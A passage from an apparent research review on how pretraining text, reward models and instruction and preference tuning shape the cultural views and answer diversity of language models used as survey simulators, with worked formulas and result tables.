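Developers then filter the crawled pages, because many contain spam, boilerplate or pornography. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It was a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random web pages. It gave each new document a probability of being "high quality". They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, whose locations they could match to census data.

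The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Average scores were about one point higher where local home values were double, or where the urban share was 14 percentage points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points above those about food. Reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same, so the filter did not select for accuracy.

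This shows how a filter can select writers by social position without anyone intending it. All the newspapers were American and in English, though, so the study couldn't test whether the filter also discarded more text by Kenyans or Indians. And developers have changed their filters since 2020.

### What a model learns from uneven text

During pretraining, a model improves by giving each possible next word a probability close to how often that word follows similar text in the corpus. If nothing in a prompt indicates who is writing, the best prediction is a mixture of the views of everyone who writes such text:

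P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | group) × P(group | prompt)

Argyle and colleagues took the size of each group from a survey. Here, the size comes from the corpus. P(group | prompt) is the share the group wrote of the corpus text that fits the prompt.

Suppose Western writers average 7 on a ten-point question and other writers average 3, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group, and Western writers produced 80% of the relevant text. The combined distribution has an average of 6.2. Its variance is the variance within the groups (4) plus the variance between their averages (0.8 × 0.2 × 4² = 2.56), so its standard deviation is about 2.6. If a model's answers follow this distribution regardless of which population the prompt names, their average will be 0.8 points too low for the Western group and 3.2 points too high for the other, but spread retention will be 1.28 for both.

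Uneven pretraining text can therefore shift the average simulated answer far from a non-Western population's true average without making the answers any less varied. Naming a country in the prompt should reduce this error by giving more weight to that country's writers, but only if the pretraining data contains enough of their text for the model to associate the name with their views.

### Tracing cultural bias to the text

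*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) finds a less obvious way that pretraining text contributes to bias. Earlier work had found that models working in Arabic favour Western names, foods and places even where only Arab ones make sense. Naous and Xu collected 58,086 such Arab and Western terms in both Arabic and English, and 367 passages to put them in. In one test, a model had to pick out the term from the passage. The table gives the percentage that Llama 3.3 70B got right.

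| Type of term | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The model performed much better on Arab terms in English than in Arabic, and the gap between Arab and Western terms nearly disappeared in English. Even in Arabic, the gap did not appear in every category, as the row for drinks shows. When filling a blank in a passage about Arab life, models also favored Western terms less often in English than in Arabic, except for food and drinks, where they performed poorly in both languages.

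Rarity in the training text alone does not explain why models find Arab terms difficult. Models did badly on terms that appeared fewer than ten times, but also on those that appeared more than a million times, and they did best on terms in between. Many of the most frequent terms are ordinary Arabic words with a second meaning. "Makloube", for example, is a rice dish and also an adjective meaning "flipped". Western names in Arabic script rarely have a second meaning. Models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on common Arab place names with a second meaning, while most were near 90% on those without one.

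Persian, Urdu and other languages that use the Arabic script add to the ambiguity. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Persian word for "weight". Splitting text into tokens makes this worse, because a very common word usually becomes a single token that has to represent all its meanings. Models did worst on single-token terms. This problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, and removing Western text from the corpus would not fix it.

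Developers of leading models do not publish their training text, so Naous and Xu had to estimate how often terms appeared in it using mC4, a public corpus with 0.96 billion lines of Arabic and 3.1 billion of English. Recognising names, such as those of towns, is also very different from having views on subjects such as divorce. Their results make it doubtful that more Arabic text alone would remove the Western lean in Arabic, but they don't show why models lean Western on survey questions asked in English.

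The open OLMo models allow a more direct check because their training text is public. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model more often mentioned items it had memorised in connection with a culture when that culture appeared often in the training text. For some cultures that appeared rarely, it mentioned no such items. It also mentioned extremely common items regardless of the culture. Scarcity does seem to matter here, at least for knowledge about a culture.

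*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo-2-32B's training text for phrases from the model's moral judgements. Most matches came from pretraining text, especially general web pages, but matches for answers in languages other than English came more often from later stages of training. A match shows only where the model could have learned some wording, not that it would have judged differently without that text.

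### Values that reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that values survive later training. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices. Christian and colleagues asked whether the reward model keeps some of the original model's values.

Their method, exhaustive token search, uses a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Most of the same team had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

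In the new study, researchers tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. For this comparison, the researchers ranked only words from dictionaries compiled by psychologists, not the whole vocabulary. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

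The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which makes it unlikely that the models simply gave higher scores to words they had seen more often. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models, since their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

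Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models underneath. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, and found it both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the base models. To search the whole vocabulary for differences between two language models, they used this score:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, give a token. In theory, training on a reward multiplies a token's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. The difference between the logarithms of p and q therefore acts like the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The first factor stops very rare tokens from dominating. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 20% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is 0.4 × 1.10, or 0.44. If the probabilities are one in a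 billion and one in a million, the difference in logarithms is much larger (6.9), but the score is only about 0.000003.

Of more than 85,000 tokens scored as answers for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this by pairing each of several Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

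To test whether preference training can remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a different data set, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two after that much training. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's behaviour.

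Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a different method, a psychological model of how people weigh competing aims when they speak politely. They found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects on how language models make these trade-offs than the choice of feedback data or alignment method.

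This is strong evidence that a developer who trains a reward model on people's preferences also passes on values from the base model. It doesn't show that those values are WEIRD, because Christian and colleagues compared models with one another and not with any human population. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so the developer's country can't explain why they differ. Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, but because Gemma leans the same way, this isn't clear evidence of a Chinese influence. The Llama-based models also ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did. Respect for authority belongs at the traditional end of the cultural map, so "more Western" is a poor description of how Llama differs from Gemma.

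The study also does not identify which text is responsible. The base models differ in architecture and in how they divide text into tokens, as well as in training data.

### Models trained on Chinese and Arabic

If pretraining text determined a model's values in a simple way, models trained on more Chinese or Arabic should move towards China or the Arab countries on the cultural map. The Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested stayed in the self-expression half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place AceGPT-7B, a model adapted to Arabic, because it refused a question. As an illustration, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* fills in the missing answer with the middle of the scale, which puts AceGPT near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They don't endorse this estimate because it depends on an invented answer.

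AceGPT is a weak test because its developers began with Llama, which had already learned from a great deal of English text, and then trained it further on Arabic. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models adapted to Persian. Researchers can remove a fact from the Persian text, but they can't remove what the model has already learned in English. If AceGPT had given Western answers, they might have come from Llama's English training text.

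The Qwen models are a better test, since Chinese text was a large part of their training from the start. But they were also trained on English text, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked their questions in English. In the mixture formula, an English prompt gives more weight to people who write in English, so a model could have learned Chinese views but rarely express them. If so, it should express them more often when asked in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues asked in Chinese, and it made only a slight difference. That result is harder to explain by the training data, unless much of the Chinese text also leans Western, for example because it includes translations or text generated by Western models.

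### Whether mean skew and lost spread have different causes

A base model shows more directly what pretraining alone produces. Ziaei found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a spread retention of 1.21 for WEIRD countries and 1.22 for the others. As the mixture example predicts, answers were somewhat too varied for both groups, with no extra loss of spread for non-Western populations. The gap between the groups appeared only after developers trained the model as an assistant. These results suggest that the pretraining text may cause the mean skew while later training causes the loss of spread.

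The match with the example is partly a coincidence. Ziaei took the single most probable reply to each persona, so the spread comes from differences between personas, not from repeated draws from a mixture. Much of that spread may be noise, since the base model matched 50.3% of people's answers, while always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6%.

Noise of this kind can hide a real gap. Suppose the persona accounts for a spread of 0.5 for Americans and 0.2 for Nigerians, relative to the human standard deviation, and random error adds a spread of 1.1 to both. Variances add, so spread retention is √(0.5² + 1.1²) = 1.21 for Americans and √(0.2² + 1.1²) = 1.12 for Nigerians. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.09. A study with six questions could easily miss a gap that small, since Ziaei's 95% intervals extend almost 0.2 on either side. But the base model's answers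 can't all be noise, because its distributions were closer to the human ones, by Wasserstein distance, than those of any other model in the study.

Pretraining could also directly reduce the spread of simulated opinions. If a model has read only a few stereotyped descriptions of Ethiopians, it may have learned to treat their many different opinions as one. Ziaei thinks it plausible that spread is reduced most where pretraining text is scarce, but did not measure how much text there was about each country.

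An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the pretraining text and the later training independently. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to change the text by altering one property of the pretraining data, training a model on the altered version and measuring how its behaviour changes. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, notes that comparing a model before and after each training stage gives only correlations. It proposes training an open base model with and without the suspect examples.

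One could test this for survey answers by pretraining two copies of a model on equal amounts of English text about the same subjects. Nigerians would have written 5% of the text for one copy and 40% for the other. Using only English keeps the effect of language separate from that of culture. Both copies would then receive identical instruction tuning, and the researchers would also keep the untuned versions. All four models would answer the same questions, once in the role of Nigerians and once in the role of Americans.

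| Explanation | Effect of more text by Nigerians | Effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes the skew, tuning the lost spread | Less mean skew for Nigerians, same spread | Same mean skew, less spread |
| Text causes both | Less mean skew for Nigerians, more realistic spread | Little change |
| Tuning causes both | Little change | More mean skew, less spread |
| Scarce text makes tuning more damaging | Little change in spread before tuning, more spread kept after it | Most spread lost in the copy with 5% |

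Pretraining both copies from scratch would be expensive. Starting from a finished base model would be cheaper but would have the same problem as AceGPT, since the earlier text would still influence the answers. The researchers would also have to correct for noise, for example by wording each persona in several ways and subtracting the variance between the resulting answers. Otherwise, a base model whose answers vary erratically with the prompt would appear to have kept the full range of Nigerian opinion.

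## How instruction tuning and preference tuning change whose views a model expresses

Some developers release a model at several stages of its training, so outsiders can compare its answers before and after each stage. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) makes this comparison for two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the assistants developers built from them. These models have only 7 billion parameters and are now out of date, but the history of one assistant, Starling, shows who makes the decisions at each stage.

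### From Mistral to Starling

Mistral AI trained the base model on a dataset of internet text that it did not release. Another team then instruction-tuned the model into an assistant, OpenChat 3.5, using example answers from at least eight collections. People wrote the answers in one of these, OpenAssistant, but language models generated those in others, such as ShareGPT and Open-Orca. For preference tuning, Starling's developers had GPT-4 rank answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to make the assistant's answers score higher. Of the four finished assistants in the study, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human rankings.

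Ryan and colleagues first tested how well the models understood different dialects of English. Each model read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, and then had to guess the word itself. The base Mistral model was right about 8% of the time for American, Indian and Nigerian players alike. Instruction tuning raised its accuracy by 36.3 percentage points for American players, 27.9 for Nigerians and 20.3 for Indians. Across the models in the study, the gap between dialects rose from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. The final tuning step, which produced Starling, made no significant difference.

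The study also used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had all answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points more similar to Nigerians' than to Americans'. Llama 2 Chat's answers were 3.5 points more similar to Americans'. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and over China from 1.4 to 3.1, while Germany and Australia kept their positions relative to the United States. The other assistants showed similar trends.

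These shifts are modest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options, which makes them resemble whichever population is most divided, so Llama 2's initial resemblance to Nigeria doesn't mean it had learned Nigerian views. Some of the move away from Nigeria may have happened only because tuning made the model's answers less evenly spread.

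The reward model had a much stronger national bias, but Starling did not acquire it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as answers. On average, only Morocco ranked above the United States. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the respondents' ranking. But Starling's preferences remained close to those of the other Mistral-based models and had little relation to the reward model's, probably because such questions rarely came up in preference tuning. A reward model can inherit values from its base model, as Christian and colleagues showed, but it passes them on only through the prompts and answers it scores during training.

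### Example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions more closely. They tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them at regular intervals during tuning with 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration, abortion and climate change. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

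Bhatia and colleagues compared two common sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. Neither is meant to teach political views, but of the examples on the subjects they tested, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The tuned models' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from the smaller Llama model by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral one.

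OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to be cautious on sensitive subjects, so a developer who uses WildChat adopts some of that caution, probably without meaning to. But the study does not compare the models with any population, so it can't show whether the new stances are more Western.

Instruction tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, which is to give a high probability to the text in the examples. This objective does not in itself favour the majority. Suppose 70% of the example answers to a question are "yes" and 30% are "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Training maximises

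0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

If 70% of the examples answer a question "yes", the instruction-tuning objective is highest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, so the model learns the mix of answers in the examples. If it said "yes" 99% of the time, the penalty on the "no" examples would more than cancel out the gain on the "yes" examples. Instruction tuning can still narrow a model's answers if the examples have little variety. Thousands of answers from one careful assistant contain much less disagreement than the web pages used in pretraining.

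Of the training stages, instruction tuning can also have the largest effect on safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that in one line of OLMo 3 models, instruction tuning cut the rate of unsafe answers on one test from 39.0% to 3.0%. After preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the rate was 3.9%.

### Rankings that contain little about values

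Bhatia and colleagues continued training their models on two popular sets of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared three training methods. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is the reinforcement-learning method used to train Starling and Llama 2 Chat. The other two, DPO and SimPO, don't use a reward model, and SimPO also doesn't compare the model with its earlier version.

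They conclude that preference tuning rarely changes the stances that a model learned from the example answers. The most common stance did rarely change, but some of the shifts in probability were not small. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change. The increase on immigration was larger than the effect of Alpaca on that subject.

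The usual preference data has a limited effect on a model's stance because the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same side, differing mostly in length, tone or style. If both answers favour immigration, the ranking doesn't show whether the rater does. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO did not change it, because its objective penalises departures from the instruction-tuned model, but it allowed larger changes when the researchers weakened this penalty. The model's stance after tuning depends on the developer's choice of algorithm and settings as well as on the raters.

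*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists other choices developers make, including which raters to use, what instructions to give them, and whether to keep their disagreements or average them out. Developers often give incomplete reasons for these choices, or none.

Developers must also decide which ratings to trust. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In their data, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters may reduce noise, but it also changes what the model learns about harm.

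### Preferences that no candidate answer expresses

Even a representative group of raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who tell a chatbot about a loss, where one wants comfort that draws on their faith and another prefers secular advice. If all the candidate answers are secular, the religious user can still pick the kindest or the clearest, but the data won't show that they wanted a religious one, even if more religious raters are added.

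Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to find out how often this happens. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. For the main analysis, which covers the two dimensions of the cultural map, the researchers scored secular-rational and self-expression answers as 1, balanced ones as 0.5, and traditional and survival ones as 0, then averaged each person's scores.

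The average person in each country was near the middle on both dimensions, but many people were clearly on one side or the other. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, answers from all 21 models almost always fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

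The models' English answers matched 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues calculated this by taking the lowest score that any model had on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. This method favors the models because it counts a person who is far more secular than any model as a match. But the figure may also be too low, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, and these choices may have come disproportionately from people who like how models already answer.

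Developers usually obtain candidate answers by sampling from a model several times. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a set of four sampled answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a set of ten answers would include a traditional one only about a third of the time.

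In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The prompt did not name any values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. The models could therefore write such answers but rarely did by default.

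The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a rater's preferences from the more varied sets. They had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred one end of a dimension, such as the traditional one, and trained Llama models on its choices. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. Models trained on ordinary candidates scored close to 50%, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from a single model scored around 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, this shows that models could learn the preference from the more varied sets, but not that people with traditional values would like the new answers.

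Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The method depends heavily on how the model that writes the candidates interprets "diverse values". Four in ten of the test sets still had no traditional answer.

### How a divided group of raters becomes one answer

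Suppose the candidates do cover both sides of a question, and 70% of raters prefer answer A while 30% prefer answer B. Reward models and DPO usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. For the rule to predict that 70% of raters choose A, the difference between the scores has to be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The language model then learns to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier version. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution to this problem:

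new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The developer sets β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. In the example, training multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The table shows the result for a model that gave A and B equal probability before training.

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
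| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With a low β, a 30% minority almost disappears from the model's answers, even though the reward model captures its size correctly. A β of 1 preserves the split only because the model began with even odds. If the model had already chosen A 70% of the time, training with the same β would raise this to 84%. Real training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the shift more reliably than its size.

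The formula also does not depend on who the raters are. If the 70% are American and the 30% Nigerian, and the prompts do not indicate the user's country, the tuned model will give Nigerians the American answer.

### Lost spread at each stage of Tulu 3

Ziaei measured how much disagreement remained after each stage of Tulu 3's training. The test used 10,000 pairs, each consisting of a World Values Survey participant and a question. The participants came from five WEIRD countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). The last row of the table shows a version that Ziaei trained further with DPO on the answers to 15 other survey questions.

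| Stage | Exact matches | σ_r, WEIRD countries | σ_r, other countries | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Preference-tuned version after survey fine-tuning | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

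Instruction tuning removed about half of the spread overall and opened a gap between the two groups of countries, while accuracy rose by less than one point. Preference tuning restored a little of the spread. These results agree with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that example answers matter more than the later rankings, and suggest that the narrowing in Tulu 3 came mostly from the examples. The Bradley-Terry calculation's pressure towards the majority may have had little effect at this stage because few of the rankings concerned survey opinions.

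Training on the survey itself made the model more accurate and brought its distributions closer to the human ones, but it reduced the spread again. The loss was largest for Nigeria, where spread retention fell to 0.11, so the simulated answers of 660 Nigerians were almost identical for each question. Yet the model matched 60.9% of Nigerians' answers and only 53.1% of Americans', so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have thought it simulated Nigerians better.

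The Bradley-Terry calculation helps explain this result. Each of Ziaei's training pairs set a participant's own answer, which was preferred, against a different answer someone else gave to the same question. If people with the same persona split 70/30, then 70% of the pairs favour the majority answer. With Ziaei's β of 0.05, training to the exact solution would multiply the odds of the majority answer by (0.7/0.3)^20, or about 23 million. The method is meant to teach the model how one person differs from another, but it also trains the model not to give minority answers when people share a persona.

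### Why a good guess varies less than people do

Ziaei gives a more general explanation of the lost spread. Call a person's answer Y and their persona X. The average answer of everyone with that persona is E[Y|X], and the variance of human answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

If Y is a person's answer and X is their persona, the total variance in answers, Var(Y), is the variance between the average answers of different personas, Var(E[Y|X]), plus the average variance among people who share a persona, E[Var(Y|X)]. Neither term can be negative, so Var(E[Y|X]) is at most Var(Y). A simulator that always gives the average answer for a persona will therefore vary less than people do, unless the persona fully determines their answers.

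Suppose two personas describe equally large groups of people, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the human answers have a variance of 0.25. A simulator that answers with each group's average gives 0.6 and 0.4, which have a variance of only 0.01. Its spread retention is therefore √(0.01/0.25), or 0.2.

The usual training objective for language models rewards a model for learning the full split of answers, such as the 60/40 split in the earlier example of instruction tuning. Ziaei argues that this objective leads to this average, but the average is the best guess under a different objective, squared error. With the usual objective, the spread disappears only if something makes the model give one answer to everyone with the same persona, such as a later stage of training or a rule that always takes the most probable answer.

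A simulator that gives the most common answer for each persona can keep either more or less spread than one that gives the average. In the 60/40 example, it answers yes for everyone with the first persona and no for everyone with the second, so its spread retention is 1, even though its answer is wrong for 40% of people. If the shares saying yes were 90% and 70%, it would answer yes for everyone and its spread retention would be 0, while a simulator that gives the average would have a retention of 0.25.

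From the full survey data, Ziaei estimates that a simulator giving the average answer for each persona would have a spread retention of 0.31 for Nigeria and 0.29 to 0.41 for the WEIRD countries. The tuned model's spread retention was well below 0.31 for Nigeria but 0.70 to 0.87 for the WEIRD countries. Ziaei concludes that the model ignored information about Nigerians in their personas. That is probably right, but a simulator could also ignore this information and still correctly identify the most common answer for each persona, if that answer was the same for nearly all Nigerians.

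Part of the gap could therefore come from the choice of questions. There were only six, on the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, homosexuality, and wife-beating. On some of these, a large majority in several of the non-WEIRD countries gives the same answer. The model was also most accurate in Indonesia and Ethiopia, where it lost much of the spread in answers, as one would expect if many people there agree. Kenya fits this explanation less well, since the model matched only 51.7% of Kenyans' answers but its spread retention was also low, at 0.25.

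All the prompts were in English, and the personas contained some information about the answers to two of the six questions. Without those two questions, the tuned model's overall spread retention fell from 0.50 to 0.43, so this overlap does not explain the loss of spread.

### Rewards and temperature

A developer might try to preserve disagreement by rewarding each simulated answer according to how common it is among people. Suppose 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, and the reward equals the frequency of the answer. A model that says yes with probability p earns on average

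0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

If 70% of people answer yes to a question, and a model's reward for each answer is the share of people who gave that answer, a model that matches the population by saying yes 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58. A model that always says yes gets 0.70. The reward therefore favours a model that never gives the minority answer, even though it is based on how often people gave each answer.

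Ziaei tried a reward of this kind on Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model. The training used a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the answer's frequency divided by that of the most common answer, so in the example the two strategies would earn 1.00 and 0.83, and the majority answer would still earn the higher reward. This training increased accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but reduced spread retention from 0.73 to 0.21. A reward for matching the individual's answer had almost no effect on either measure. To reward disagreement, a developer would have to score many answers together and compare their distribution with the human one.

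Raising the temperature did not bring back the lost spread either. Ziaei's main results use a temperature of 0, so the model always gives its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it draws answers according to their probabilities. If the model had learned the full range of opinion and always choosing the top answer had hidden it, a temperature of 1 should have restored most of the spread. But for the version of Tulu 3 trained on the survey, only 3.7% of the answers changed and spread retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model had put nearly all its probability on one answer. Ziaei did not test higher temperatures.

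Ziaei also replaced about 5% of this model's answers with answers from the original Qwen 3.5 9B. Spread retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on the data held back for this test, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. The answer distributions also moved slightly closer to the human ones. But Qwen matched only 39% of people's answers on the same data, fewer than always giving the most common answer would match. Some of the restored variety was therefore probably error.

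### The Qwen exception

The gap between WEIRD and other countries in Tulu 3 also appeared in all the tuned models Ziaei tested from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, where spread retention was at least 0.20 lower for the non-WEIRD countries. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the gap was at most 0.08, and it disappeared after instruction tuning on the survey, when spread retention was 0.68 for both groups.

This could mean Alibaba's training data or methods treat the two groups of countries more equally. But Qwen was also the smallest and least accurate model in the comparison, and inaccurate answers can vary for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. Testing a larger Qwen model would help separate these explanations. Ziaei describes the original Qwen model as "unaligned", but its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so the study doesn't show how it changed from its base version.

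Tuning does reduce the variety of another Qwen model's answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) put 200 questions to the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each. Grouped by similar wording, the base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.3 clusters on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.6. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and did not survey opinion in any country. So the exception in Ziaei's study is the small gap between countries, and it does not mean that Qwen models keep their variety when tuned.

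### Base and tuned models as simulators

If tuning removes disagreement, researchers might do better to simulate people with base models. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. In the first test, the prompt described a person who liked, disliked or was neutral towards a group, such as a Christian who disliked atheists. The model had to complete a sentence giving that person's opinion.

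With the same prompt, about 40% of the tuned models' replies moralised about the view, and two thirds contained remarks made as an AI assistant. Both figures were around 1% for the base models. An instruction not to editorialise or respond as an assistant reduced these remarks to almost a quarter, but refusals became more common. Even with this instruction, only about 60% of the tuned models' replies matched the attitude in the prompt, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. A third of the prompts specified dislike, but only about 9% of the tuned models' replies contained anything negative.

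In the second test, the models played 1,322 real Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The tuned models followed the instructions better and almost never refused, while base models tended to keep writing after the fourth word. But tuning overcorrected the tone, from more negative than the participants to more positive. The participants also described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced this difference in the models' answers. A company may welcome that in an assistant, but it makes a simulation of American opinion less accurate.

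In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest that base and tuned models are good at different tasks. In emulation, a model answers many times as individual people, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states what share of a population would choose each answer. They tested three pairs of models on 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. For comparison, a simulator that gave every option an equal share would score 0.582.

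| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

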